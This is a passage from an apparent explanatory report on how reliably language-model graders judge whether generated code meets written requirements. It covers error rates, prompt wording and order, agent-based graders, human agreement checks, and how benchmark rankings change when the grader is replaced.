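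The human check in SWE-Recreation covered 20 samples, and a sample this small adds further uncertainty. Even a grader that matched people on all 20 could still be wrong 14% of the time, because a grader with that error rate would get a perfect result in about 5% of such checks.

An agreement rate measured on many requirements is less precise than it seems if the requirements come from only a few projects. For 80% agreement on 546 independent requirements, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way. But the requirements in E2EDevBench came from ten projects, and one confusing project can cause many disagreements. If verdicts on the same project have a correlation of just 0.1, the margin grows to about 8 or 9 points. The gap between the students' agreement with each other and their agreement with the model is smaller than this margin.

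The sample also has to contain enough unmet requirements. In the earlier example with 100 items, the grader wrongly accepted 10 of the 15 unmet ones, or 67%, but with so few unmet items the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 88%. Adding 100 items that the software clearly meets would raise overall agreement but would not narrow this interval. Researchers would learn more by adding programs with known faults and by having raters record their verdicts before they see the grader's.

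## Language models that judge by reading the code

The simplest automatic grader is a language model that receives a requirement and the code, runs nothing, and answers yes or no. To judge R1, it would find the code that saves a booking and check whether it compares the new times with the existing ones. Nobody has to set up a testing environment or know the names of the program's functions in advance, so this grader avoids failures like the `get_annotation` one. But it has to predict what the code will do, so it can mark an unmet requirement as met or a met one as unmet.

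### Correct programs that models reject

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured both kinds of error with programs whose right verdict was supposedly known. The programs came from over 700 short Python tasks in HumanEval, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) and QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known defects. Each task has a requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged one program at a time, with three prompts. The first required only a verdict on whether the code meets the requirement. The second also required an explanation, and the third required an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program. In both, the verdict came before the explanation.

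The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected.

| Model | HumanEval: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
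| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

Every model rejected more correct programs with the third prompt than with the first, on all three benchmarks. On MBPP, the increase ranged from 4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5 for Gemini to 52 for GPT-4o. Asking for an explanation alone had no consistent effect. It made Mistral more lenient. On HumanEval, Mistral's false rejections fell from 35.9% to 31.1% and its false acceptances rose from 6.7% to 14.6%.

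Stricter prompts did catch some bugs. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs when asked only for a verdict and almost none when also asked for an explanation and a fix. But the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of cases the model reported faulty logic, often without an example to show it. In 14% it added a requirement, as a grader would if it rejected a correct program for R1 because the program doesn't check whether the meeting fits within office hours. In 13% it reported an error at a boundary that the program handled correctly, and in 12% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

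The explanations sometimes contradicted the verdicts. When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it had usually rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. Gemini more often accepted a program and then described a defect in it. GPT-4o also identified these contradictions, so the counts of contradictions depend on a model's judgement too.

To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen propose a filter that tests the grader's fix. If the grader rejects a program and supplies a corrected one, the filter runs both on the benchmark's tests and on further inputs that GPT-4o generates. It changes the verdict to "met" if the original passes and the fix fails, or if both pass and give the same outputs, since the fix was then unnecessary. It keeps the rejection if the original fails and the fix passes. If both fail, the grader gets up to two more attempts.

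Averaged over the five models, the filter reduced false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances usually rose slightly. However, a grader with this filter no longer judges only by reading the code, and an evaluator who already has good tests could run them instead.

### What false rejections do to a requirement score

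Suppose an application meets 80 of 100 requirements, and GPT-4o grades it with the same error rates as on MBPP.

| Prompt | Met items accepted | Unmet items accepted | Reported as met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 80 × 0.641 = 51.3 | 20 × 0.037 = 0.7 | 52 |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 80 × 0.121 = 9.7 | about 0 | 10 |

The application is the same in both rows, but its score falls from 52% to 10% because the evaluator asked the grader for more detail.

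These errors distort the score in the same way as a test suite's errors do. An evaluator who knows the false rejection rate *f* and the false acceptance rate *g* can therefore work backwards from the share reported as met, *q*, to the true share, *p*, by solving the earlier formula for the measured score:

p = (q − g) / (1 − f − g)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. For the first prompt, it gives (0.520 − 0.037) / (1 − 0.359 − 0.037) = 0.483 / 0.604, or 80%. For the second row of the table, it gives 0.097 / 0.121, also 80%.

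The second estimate is much less reliable because its divisor is small. One more item reported as met raises the corrected score by 1.7 points with the first prompt and by 8.3 points with the prompt that asks for a fix. With the latter prompt, the corrected score would be 99% if the grader accepted 12 items instead of 10. Differences of this size are likely, since the corrected score has a standard deviation of about 7 points with the first prompt and 24 with the other if the grader's errors are independent. When *f* and *g* add up to 1, the grader reports the same share of items as met whatever the software does, and the formula divides by zero.

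The error rates also have to be right for the software being checked, and they are hard to determine even on a fixed benchmark. Jin and Chen report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 36.0% of correct HumanEval programs with the third prompt in their main experiment, and 46.0% in the runs for the filter. If the rates from the filter runs applied, an evaluator who used those from the main experiment would correct the score to 68% instead of 80%.

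Even a perfect correction fixes only the total. A developer looking for requirements that still need work would get a list that includes dozens the software already meets.

### Newer models and corrected labels

Most of the models in this experiment are old. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, and also checked whether the programs had been accurately labelled as correct or buggy.

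The tests released for MBPP define their checks but never run them, so any program that loads will pass. The benchmark's 533 pairs cover only 91 different requirements, and each correct program appears about six times, so one wrong label can count against a grader repeatedly. Of the 528 different buggy programs, 277 do not compile, mostly because of indentation errors, which the prompts tell the grader to ignore. Except for indentation, 28 of these are identical to a correct program. A grader that followed its instructions and accepted them would be counted as making 28 false acceptances.

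Farrag first removed programs whose labels disagreed with the strongest available tests and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. He later looked for inputs that would make the remaining "correct" programs fail, concentrating on those the models had rejected, and found defects in 79 programs.

| False rejection rate | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
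| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, after the first check | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, after the search for defects | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same programs and scoring, so the improvement between them comes mainly from the newer models, although some of their settings also differed. The remaining rows show how much a measured error rate depends on the reference verdicts. Many rejections originally counted as false were right. When Farrag systematically examined the rejected programs, he found 39 more that were defective, and a model had already named the defect in 29 of them.

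The rates in the last row are probably a little too low, because a defect that every model missed was likely to escape the search as well, and the program would then count as correct and rightly accepted. Some defects are minor, such as wrong results only at the limits of a number type. If programs with only this kind of defect count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

Asking for an explanation and a fix still increased false rejections, but by only 2.2 percentage points on the final labels. False acceptances stayed at about 1% with both prompts. In the example with 80 met requirements, these models would report about 75 as met with the more demanding prompt, compared with 10 for GPT-4o.

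Even a small error rate per requirement can greatly change the complete delivery rate. If a grader wrongly rejects 5.9% of met requirements and its errors are independent, an application that meets all 17 of its requirements has only a 36% chance (0.941¹⁷) of being graded as meeting them all.

The error rates behind these averages also vary by grader and by kind of code. After the first check, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of correct programs with the third prompt, while GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%. The average rejection rate was 8.8% on the Python version of HumanEval and 21.5% on the Java version. An evaluator can't safely use an error rate from one benchmark to correct scores on another.

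Farrag also tested the filter, which lowered false rejections of Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6% on the labels from the first check. It did almost as well with only the examples printed in the requirement, so its success does not depend on the benchmark's hidden tests. The filter kept 82 rejections because the program and the fix gave different outputs. It was right to keep 57 of these, because the requirement supported the fix's output.

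### Giving the reason before the verdict

Models also often reject correct code in digital hardware. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of correct and buggy circuit designs in the language Verilog. Eleven models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy designs. The share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. The twelfth model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted 26.3% of the buggy designs and rejected 41.2% of the correct ones.

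The models normally gave their verdict before explaining it. In 15 answers, the model then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4 31B, for example, called a design correct and then explained why it was buggy. Language models write their answers from beginning to end, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot change it.

Mahmud therefore changed the prompt to make the model give its reason before the verdict and trace the circuit's behaviour step by step. Together, the two changes raised the accuracy of three models by 11 to 16 points. He also tested each change alone on these models. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average, while asking for a trace after the verdict lowered it by 1 point. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length before answering.

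Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model did not help. On 93% to 94% of the designs, all five answers gave the same verdict, so most of the errors were systematic.

The order may also explain part of Jin and Chen's result, since their prompts asked for the verdict first. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), an earlier version of their study, tested two prompts that put the analysis first. One told the model to list the requirement's obligations and check the code against each. The other told it to describe what the program should do and what the code does, then compare the two. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of correct HumanEval programs with the verdict-only prompt, 72.0% with the list of obligations and 85.4% with the comparison.

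On MBPP, however, the list of obligations reduced GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs from 63.7% to 48.3%. This version of the study also contained no buggy programs, so a prompt that made the model accept everything would have scored 100%. Mahmud's experiment included both correct and buggy code, so it is better evidence for putting the reason first.

Mahmud also found that the choice of buggy code affects the measured error rates. On 42 designs, he compared real mistakes by code-writing models with artificial faults, such as a swapped operator. The 12 graders missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. An evaluator who measures false acceptance with planted faults may therefore set *g* too low in the correction formula.

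### Buggy code that models accept

Some graders accept too much faulty code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, all now outdated, as judges of 2,686 Java and Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the same models. The tasks come from CoderEval, a benchmark whose functions often depend on other code in a project. The best grader, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of the faulty Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. On Python, it accepted 35% of the faulty functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. Its agreement with the test results was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

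Crupi and colleagues examined 15 false acceptances by each model. In 37% of these cases, the model overlooked wrong behaviour. In 32%, it lacked the information that the function had to use particular code from elsewhere in the project. In another 27%, the requirements were ambiguous, and the function fit a reasonable reading of the description but failed the tests. The researchers don't consider these cases real failures of the model. The most common cause of false rejections (33%) was that the model criticised statements that were not in the code or missed features that were.

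They also conclude that models underrate human-written code. They measured bias as the average verdict minus the average test result, counting "correct" as 1 and "wrong" as 0. GPT-4-turbo's bias was −0.47 on human-written Java functions and between 0.19 and 0.41 on model-written ones. But the researchers kept only human-written functions that passed the tests, so the average test result for those functions was 1 and the bias could not be positive, while the bias on model-written functions could be positive or negative.

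Acceptance rates in the same data provide some better evidence. A bias of −0.47 means that GPT-4-turbo accepted 53% of the human-written Java functions, all of which were correct, but it accepted 72% of all correct Java functions. It must therefore have accepted correct model-written functions more often than human-written ones. This comparison is not quite fair either, because the human-written functions cover every task, while the correct model-written ones cover only tasks that some model could solve.

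A grader's verdict can also depend on how the code is written. The researchers took 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted and changed them without affecting their behaviour, for example by renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions. If two generators have different coding styles, such a grader could score one higher even when their programs do the same thing.

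False acceptance can be the main error for newer models too, at least on related tasks. In an experiment in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex turned descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications, which state in a precise language what a program must do, and then judged them. It rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed the benchmark's checks (8%) and accepted 49 of the 191 that had failed them (26%). A model that misunderstood a problem when writing the specification may well repeat the misunderstanding when judging it.

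### Unrelated code and comments

Nearly all these experiments used short functions or single circuit designs. A grader of a whole application also has to find the code relevant to the requirement among thousands of unrelated lines.

A master's thesis at the Volvo Group, *AutoComply* (Sood and Sprenger, 2024), isolates the effect of unrelated code. The task was to decide whether a vehicle test script covers a written requirement (traceability), not whether the vehicle's software works. For one experiment, the researchers generated simple requirements with matching test steps and presented the steps either alone or inside an unrelated script, about three times as long on average.

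| Test steps for the requirement | Accuracy without unrelated code | Accuracy with unrelated code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sequence | 93% | 79% |
| 2 sequences | 95% | 84% |
| 4 sequences | 97% | 90% |

Mixtral 8x7B recognised every matching script with a single relevant sequence when that sequence stood alone, but only 66% of them when it was surrounded by unrelated code. The drop in recognition was smaller when more of the script was relevant. The model dates from 2023 and current models handle much longer inputs, so the size of the drop is probably out of date.

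On real scripts, Mixtral was right in 73% of cases, compared with 72% for a simple rule that answered yes whenever a signal name from the script appeared in the requirement. The model also relied on comments. When Sood and Sprenger deleted the comments from scripts it had accepted, it changed its verdict on 58% of them, although the scripts still did the same thing. A grader like this might accept R2 because of a comment such as "email all invitees" above code that emails only the organiser.

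### Regenerating the requirement from the code

Instead of asking a model for a verdict, an evaluator can ask it to describe the code and compare the description with the original requirement. Ponnusamy (2025), in *Bridging LLM-Generated Code and Requirements*, applied this method to 90 requirements for screens, databases and services. A model wrote code for each requirement, then received its own code and wrote the requirement that the code seemed to fulfil. The comparison produces a number:

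score = 0.7 × similarity of meaning + 0.1 × BLEU + 0.2 × completeness

Another language model converts each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the similarity of meaning is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the texts share. Completeness is the number of keywords the texts share divided by the number of distinct keywords in the two texts combined.

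One requirement was for a service that calculates the area of a circle. The regenerated version described this service but added technical details, such as the response format. It scored 0.78 for similarity, 0.12 for BLEU and 0.30 for completeness, with a total of 0.62. The keywords "json" and "query" counted against it because they were not in the original, even though a program has to return its answer in some format.

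The method could also miss serious errors. A program that does the opposite of what R1 requires could yield the description "The application accepts a booking that overlaps an existing booking of the same room". This description and R1 share four of six keywords (application, booking, overlap and room, but not "refuse" or "accept"), which gives a completeness of 0.67, more than twice the value for the circle.

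Ponnusamy did not compare the scores with tests or human verdicts, so they cannot be read as the share of requirements met. The regenerated text may be more useful than the scores, because a person who doesn't read code could notice the word "accepts".

### Rewording the grader's instructions

Jin and Chen's three prompts asked for different kinds of answer. A grader's verdict can also change when only the wording of the question changes, but models sometimes give different answers even to identical prompts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separate the two effects. Each of 25 models judged the same item twice with one wording and twice with another. The researchers then calculated:

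cost of rewording = agreement between repeats of one wording − agreement between the two wordings

Claude Haiku had to answer yes or no to whether each statement was "factually correct" in one wording and "accurate" in another. It gave the same verdict on every statement when the wording stayed the same and on 95.6% of statements when it changed.

The benchmark's 880 items come from datasets with human labels, and none of its four tasks is to judge whether code meets a requirement. The researchers withdrew an earlier version because of design faults, including two prompts in which "yes" meant opposite things.

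| Task | Possible answers | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Models from the same company tend to behave alike. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could establish a loss above two points, their threshold for practical importance, only for the first two tasks. Much of the difference between those two tasks comes from the number of possible answers. When they merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A model that can also grade a requirement as "partly met" may therefore be more sensitive to wording than one that can only answer yes or no.

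A small drop in agreement when statements are reworded doesn't always mean that a grader is reliable. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the statements through a direct connection, it agreed with itself 100% of the time on the same wording and 95.6% of the time between wordings, a drop of 4.4 points. Inside an agent program, the rates were 91% and 90%, a drop of 1.0 point. The drop was smaller because the model had become less consistent overall, which left less room for the wording to make a difference.

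If rewording the prompt changes six verdicts in 100, half in each direction, the requirement score stays the same. The score changes when one wording is stricter than the other. Sood and Sprenger had Mixtral judge each script with five different prompts and took the majority verdict. Mixtral recognised 38% of matching scripts with their original prompt but about 9% by majority verdict, probably because some of the new prompts were stricter. Combining several wordings therefore doesn't necessarily make a grader more accurate.

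## Graders that gather evidence, and what happens when the grader is replaced

A language model that judges by reading code depends on someone else to choose the code. Other graders find their own evidence. Some search the repository (the project's code and other files) for anything relevant to a requirement, as the agent grader in the DevAI study did. Others open the finished application and use it. To judge R1, the first kind would look for the code that saves bookings and trace the code connected to it, while the second would try to book the same room twice.

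### Operating the application

Kolthoff, Kretzer and colleagues (2025), in *GUISpector*, describe a grader that works only through the screen. The user supplies the application's address, the written requirements and data to type in, such as names or dates. A language model breaks each requirement into acceptance criteria. For R1, these could be that the application refuses an overlapping booking, explains why, and accepts a booking that starts when another ends. The check then runs as follows:

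1. The agent receives the requirement, its criteria, the test data and a screenshot of the application.
2. It works out which action would help to decide a criterion and names that action, such as a click at certain coordinates.
3. The system carries out the action and returns a new screenshot.
4. The agent repeats steps 2 and 3 until it is ready to judge.
5. It gives a separate verdict on each criterion, with the evidence it saw.

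The researchers tested this on five small applications, including a budget tracker and a service for booking cleaners. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote 30 requirements for each application, with three criteria per requirement. It then built the applications so that about a fifth of the requirements were unmet and another fifth were partly met, meaning that the application met some of the criteria but not all. Two of the researchers labelled all 450 criteria, agreed on 435, and then settled the rest.

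| Status of the requirement | Share that the grader identified | Share of its verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 90.6% | 91.5% |
| Partly met | 66.6% | 62.5% |
| Unmet | 85.2% | 91.7% |

Partly met requirements were the hardest for the grader to identify. The researchers suggest that these are more ambiguous, but their definition also makes them easy to misclassify. If a requirement meets two of its three criteria and the grader wrongly accepts the third, it counts as met, whereas an unmet requirement counts as met only after three such mistakes. Each application had only about six partly met requirements, and the share that the grader identified ranged from 40% to 100%.

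On individual criteria, the grader correctly identified 95.0% of those that were met and 84.9% of those that were unmet. It therefore marked about 15% of the unmet criteria as met, even though it could try every feature.

A check took 24 steps, five minutes and $0.67 on average. Every check started from a clean state, so the agent had to book a cleaning appointment before it could test whether a user can edit one. This is slow, and it makes the verdict on one feature depend on another. If the booking form is broken, for example, the grader can't reach the cancel button. *EvoWeb*, whose browser agent follows the method of WebGen-Bench, avoids much of this by including the necessary starting data in the request to the generator, so the application should already contain a booking when the grader starts.

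A grader that checks only the screen suited these five applications because each was a single web page with no outside services. For the booking application, such a grader could check the message "Invitees notified" but not the mailboxes, the log or the company calendar.

### PACE-Bench's three stages

PACE-Bench uses a grader that searches code instead. The benchmark has 43 tasks from the records of a coding platform at Alibaba, each a set of changes to an existing company codebase. The median accepted solution changed 1,465 lines in 15 files. The grader never runs the code, because end-to-end tests would require rebuilding the services and data around it.

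*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* explains how the researchers split the 43 specifications into 750 items. One automated pass reads only the specification and lists the behaviour it requires. A second pass reads only the code the developers accepted and lists what changed. A further step compares the two lists, drops incidental edits and splits compound items. Experts in each business area then checked every item for ambiguity, duplication and support in the specification, and revised or removed 56 candidates. Each item has detailed criteria, a weight and a list of permitted alternatives, all fixed before any generator is graded. A name that appears only in the accepted code can't become a requirement, which should prevent failures like the one involving `get_annotation`.

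The grader then handles each item in up to three stages:

- **Mechanical check.** A program looks for clear violations of explicit constraints, such as a required interface that is absent. It can mark an item as missing but never as covered. Anything less certain goes to the next stage.
- **Search for relevant code.** Starting from the generator's changes, the program follows calls, imports and configuration entries to collect the code that could implement the item and the connections that make it reachable. If a specific piece is absent from the collection, it searches once more and then stops.
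- **Judgment with cited evidence.** A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judges each criterion as covered, partial or missing and must cite the code that supports its answer. It cannot add criteria, and it does not see the weights or the accepted solution.

Fixed rules combine the answers. An item counts as missing if an essential criterion is missing, partial if a criterion is only partly fulfilled or a minor one is missing, and covered if the code fulfils every criterion. For the emails in R2, the second stage would collect the cancellation code, the function that sends emails and the call that links them. Without that call, invitees would get no email even if the function itself worked perfectly.

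The best generator, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 78.1 out of 100 and completed 6 of the 43 tasks. A task counted as complete if it scored at least 95 and had no missing items. Across the eight models in the main comparison, unfinished code and missing connections accounted for 72% of the lost points.

Scores were lower on tasks with more unstated requirements. The average was 75.0 where fewer than a quarter of the items had to be inferred from the specification, and 56.8 where more than half did. The generators may have missed what the specification implied, or the items may have included things that a reasonable developer would not infer. The pattern could also be due to chance, since it was one of twelve the researchers examined.

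### Controls with known answers

To check the grader, the researchers gave it code whose score they could predict.

| Submitted code | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The solution that the developers had accepted | 98.35 |
| No change | 0 |
| An unrelated change to the same codebase | 0 |
| A solution to a different task | 0 |
| The expected names, with nothing inside the functions | 4.03 |

The last control matters most for a grader that searches code, because a search finds names first. Of the control's 54 items, the grader marked 51 as missing and three as partial, and those three produced all 4.03 points. An empty function named `notify_invitees` would therefore usually earn no points.

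The accepted solutions lost points on 14 of 750 items, and the experts confirmed that all 14 losses were deserved. However, these solutions are an easy test of false rejection, because the researchers had used the same code to write the items. Correct programs with a different design, like the second reference programs in SWE-Clar, would be a harder test. The negative controls are also extreme, and none resembles the mostly complete but subtly wrong code that graders in other studies accepted.

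### Seven graders and one set of experts

The researchers also compared seven graders on the same code, written by Qwen3.7-Max. Three technical staff members had agreed on a reference verdict for each of the 750 items. An error is severe if the grader marks a covered item as missing or a missing item as covered.

| Grader | Agreement with the experts | Weighted kappa | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
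| Full method | 95.2% | 0.945 | 0.0% |
| Full method without the detailed criteria | 70.3% | 0.595 | 9.7% |
| Full method with the entire code change instead of selected evidence | 87.7% | 0.843 | 1.5% |
| Full method with one direct verdict per item | 76.3% | 0.677 | 5.9% |
| Plain language model | 77.6% | 0.686 | 4.3% |
| Plain language model with the detailed criteria | 76.0% | 0.652 | 8.3% |
| Autonomous agent with the detailed criteria | 78.0% | 0.726 | 1.5% |

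(Weighted kappa treats a confusion between neighbouring verdicts, such as covered and partial, as half an agreement.)

The detailed criteria seem to add 25 points to the full method's score, but they did not help the plain model. The autonomous agent, which chose where to search, did only slightly better than the plain model on exact agreement but made far fewer severe errors.

These figures depend on how the experts reached their verdicts. According to the review protocol, the three experts examined the requirements, the code, the "verdicts, and cited evidence", and decided whether the assigned scores were justified, so they saw a grader's verdicts before settling on their own. Those verdicts presumably came from the full method, which had graded this code for the main results. The paper nonetheless calls the experts' consensus independent, and they had no part in writing the items.

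If so, 95.2% is the share of verdicts that the experts left unchanged (714 of 750). That figure probably overstates how often they would have reached the same verdicts on their own. In the study of business questions, experts accepted the model's scores far more often than they gave similar scores independently. The gap may be smaller here because the criteria are more precise, but it can't be measured from the published data.

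The comparison with the other graders has the same weakness. The experts' reference verdicts differ from the full method's on only 4.8% of items, so another grader's agreement with the experts can differ by at most 4.8 points from its agreement with the full method. The table therefore mostly measures how closely each grader resembles the full method. Where the experts would have accepted either "covered" or "partial", they were more likely to keep the verdict they were shown. Severe errors are better evidence, since an expert would probably notice a "covered" verdict on a feature that doesn't exist.

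The experts could settle the matter with a blind check of 250 items, judging each without seeing any verdicts. They could then estimate their agreement with the grader to within about five percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if verdicts within a task are correlated.

### Accuracy on long records of coding work

The RuVerBench benchmark tests graders against reference verdicts from people who did not see the graders' answers. Peng, Qi and colleagues (*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, 2026) took 843 coding items from OctoBench and paired each with the log of a coding agent's work. Two groups labelled every item separately and then resolved their disagreements. The items cover planning, tool use and obedience to project rules as well as the requested outcome, so many concern the agent's conduct rather than the finished software.

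The logs contain 698 met items and 145 unmet ones. A grader that always answered "met" would be right 83% of the time, so the researchers use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met items accepted and the share of unmet items rejected. They calculate it for each of the four categories and average the results.

| Grader | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, average of the two groups | 90.5 |
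| GPT-5.4 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 |

The researchers ran these models in April and May 2026, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5.4 is close to the human average, but the two human groups differed widely, at 94.8 and 86.2. Both groups had also helped produce the reference. With only 145 unmet items, the margin of error for a single grader is at least three points either way, so the order of the leading models is uncertain.

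Balanced accuracy also determines how much a grader shrinks the difference between two generators. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by the factor given earlier, *a* + *r* − 1, where *a* is the share of met items the grader accepts and *r* is the share of unmet items it rejects. That factor equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For GPT-5.4 it is about 0.79, so a true difference of 20 points would appear as about 16.

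Graders with similar accuracy made different mistakes. Among the top three models, the errors of any pair overlapped by 20.6% on average. GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as mandatory. The other two were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. In one case, a rule required the agent to address the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English.

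Different models err on different items, so combining them may help more than asking one model repeatedly. The researchers tested only repeated asking, on a fifth of the items. Taking the majority of nine answers raised balanced accuracy by 0.6 to 2.9 points for four models and by 4.0 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but lowered it by 3.6 for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B gave the wrong answer more often than the right one on about a fifth of the items, so the majority vote got those items wrong.

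### One item at a time or several together

To judge 20 items, a grader can read the log once for each item, or read it once and judge them all. The logs average 49,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), so reading one 20 times means processing almost a million tokens. On the same fifth of the items, the researchers measured how balanced accuracy changed when a model judged several coding items in one call.

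| Items per call | Seed 2.0 Pro | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.9 | −4.9 | −8.9 | −20.0 |
| 3 | −11.5 | −19.3 | −27.8 | −25.6 |
| 4 | −15.7 | −23.0 | −26.0 | −31.3 |
| 5 | −25.8 | −35.4 | −31.6 | −19.7 |

All six models lost accuracy when they judged four or five items per call. Kimi K2.6 scores 84.3 on the full set when it judges items one at a time, so a loss of 31 points would leave it little better than guessing. The exact losses are uncertain because this subset contains only about 170 items, few of them unmet. Some of the loss may also come from badly formatted answers rather than poor judgement, since the researchers replaced any answer they could not read with a random verdict.

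The length of the evidence seems to matter. On research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, judging several items together changed accuracy by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. This fits PACE-Bench, where agreement fell from 95.2% to 87.7% when the model received the entire code change instead of selected evidence. An evaluator who wants to save money may therefore do better to shorten the evidence than to judge several items together.

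### Why rankings survive a new grader

Benchmarks sometimes have to change graders because companies withdraw models. In *OneDayAgent* (2026), a paper on an agent for long tasks, the system scored 80.39% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the grader. When the researchers lost access to that model, they graded the same run again with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the score fell to 77.27%. The newer model was mostly stricter. For instance, it checked whether a file existed where the old one had relied on the agent's statement.

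The earlier formula for the measured score explains what should happen to a ranking in such cases. It can be written as:

measured score = (1 − r) + p × (a + r − 1)

Here *p* is the share of items that the software really meets. If *a* and *r* are the same for every generator and add up to more than 1, the measured score always rises with *p*. The grader then ranks the generators correctly however wrong the scores are. Suppose one generator meets 80% of the items and another meets 70%:

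| Grader | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (a = 0.95, r = 0.85) | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Strict (a = 0.80, r = 0.95) | 65.0% | 57.5% |

Both graders rank the generators in the same order, but their scores differ by about 14 points, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. Apart from chance, the order changes only if a grader treats the generators differently. If the first generator's coding style led the strict grader to accept only 65% of that generator's met items, its score would be 53.0% and it would fall to second place.

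### Stable order, different levels

In *ARE-bench* (2026), which covers research tasks, two graders judged the same 9,874 checklist items from the same evidence. DeepSeek passed 82.1% and Qwen 88.0%. They disagreed on 715 items, and Qwen passed 648 of those. Random errors would have split more evenly. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same, but anyone reviewing the failures would have 1,764 items to check with DeepSeek as the grader and 1,183 with Qwen.

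All-or-nothing scoring magnifies such shifts. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on professional tasks, about 30% of them in technology. For each task, the agent can consult a "skill", a set of written instructions for that kind of work. GPT-5.5 normally grades the results, but the researchers also had Sonnet 5.5 regrade three models' work on 50 tasks.

| Model that did the work | Average share of items met: GPT-5.5 | Average share of items met: Sonnet 5.5 | Tasks with every item met: GPT-5.5 | Tasks with every item met: Sonnet 5.5 |
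|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 78.0% | 52% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 79.0% | 73.4% | 42% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4% | 66.2% | 20% | 8% |

The three models rank in the same order in every column and on the four other scores the researchers compared. But while Opus 4.8's average score fell by 4 points, its share of complete tasks fell by 22 points, because one more rejection is enough to make a task incomplete. Its lead over GLM-5.2 shrank from five tasks to one. With so few tasks, that lead could easily disappear if someone repeated the evaluation.

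A human check suggests that GPT-5.5 graded more accurately than Sonnet 5.5. By human judgment, Opus 4.8 completed 54% of the tasks, and two separate GPT-5.5 grading runs gave 52% and 56%. Sonnet 5.5 was much too strict on this sample, though its figure would have looked plausible without the human check.

*WebCraftBench* (2026), on generated web applications, reports a larger comparison. The researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the grader and kept the applications and the records of their exploration unchanged. Of the 136 possible pairs among 17 models, 130 kept their order, and no model moved more than two places. The comparison cannot show whether one grader is stricter overall, because the researchers standardise each grader's scores across the 17 models before ranking them, which removes any such difference.

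### Where the order does change

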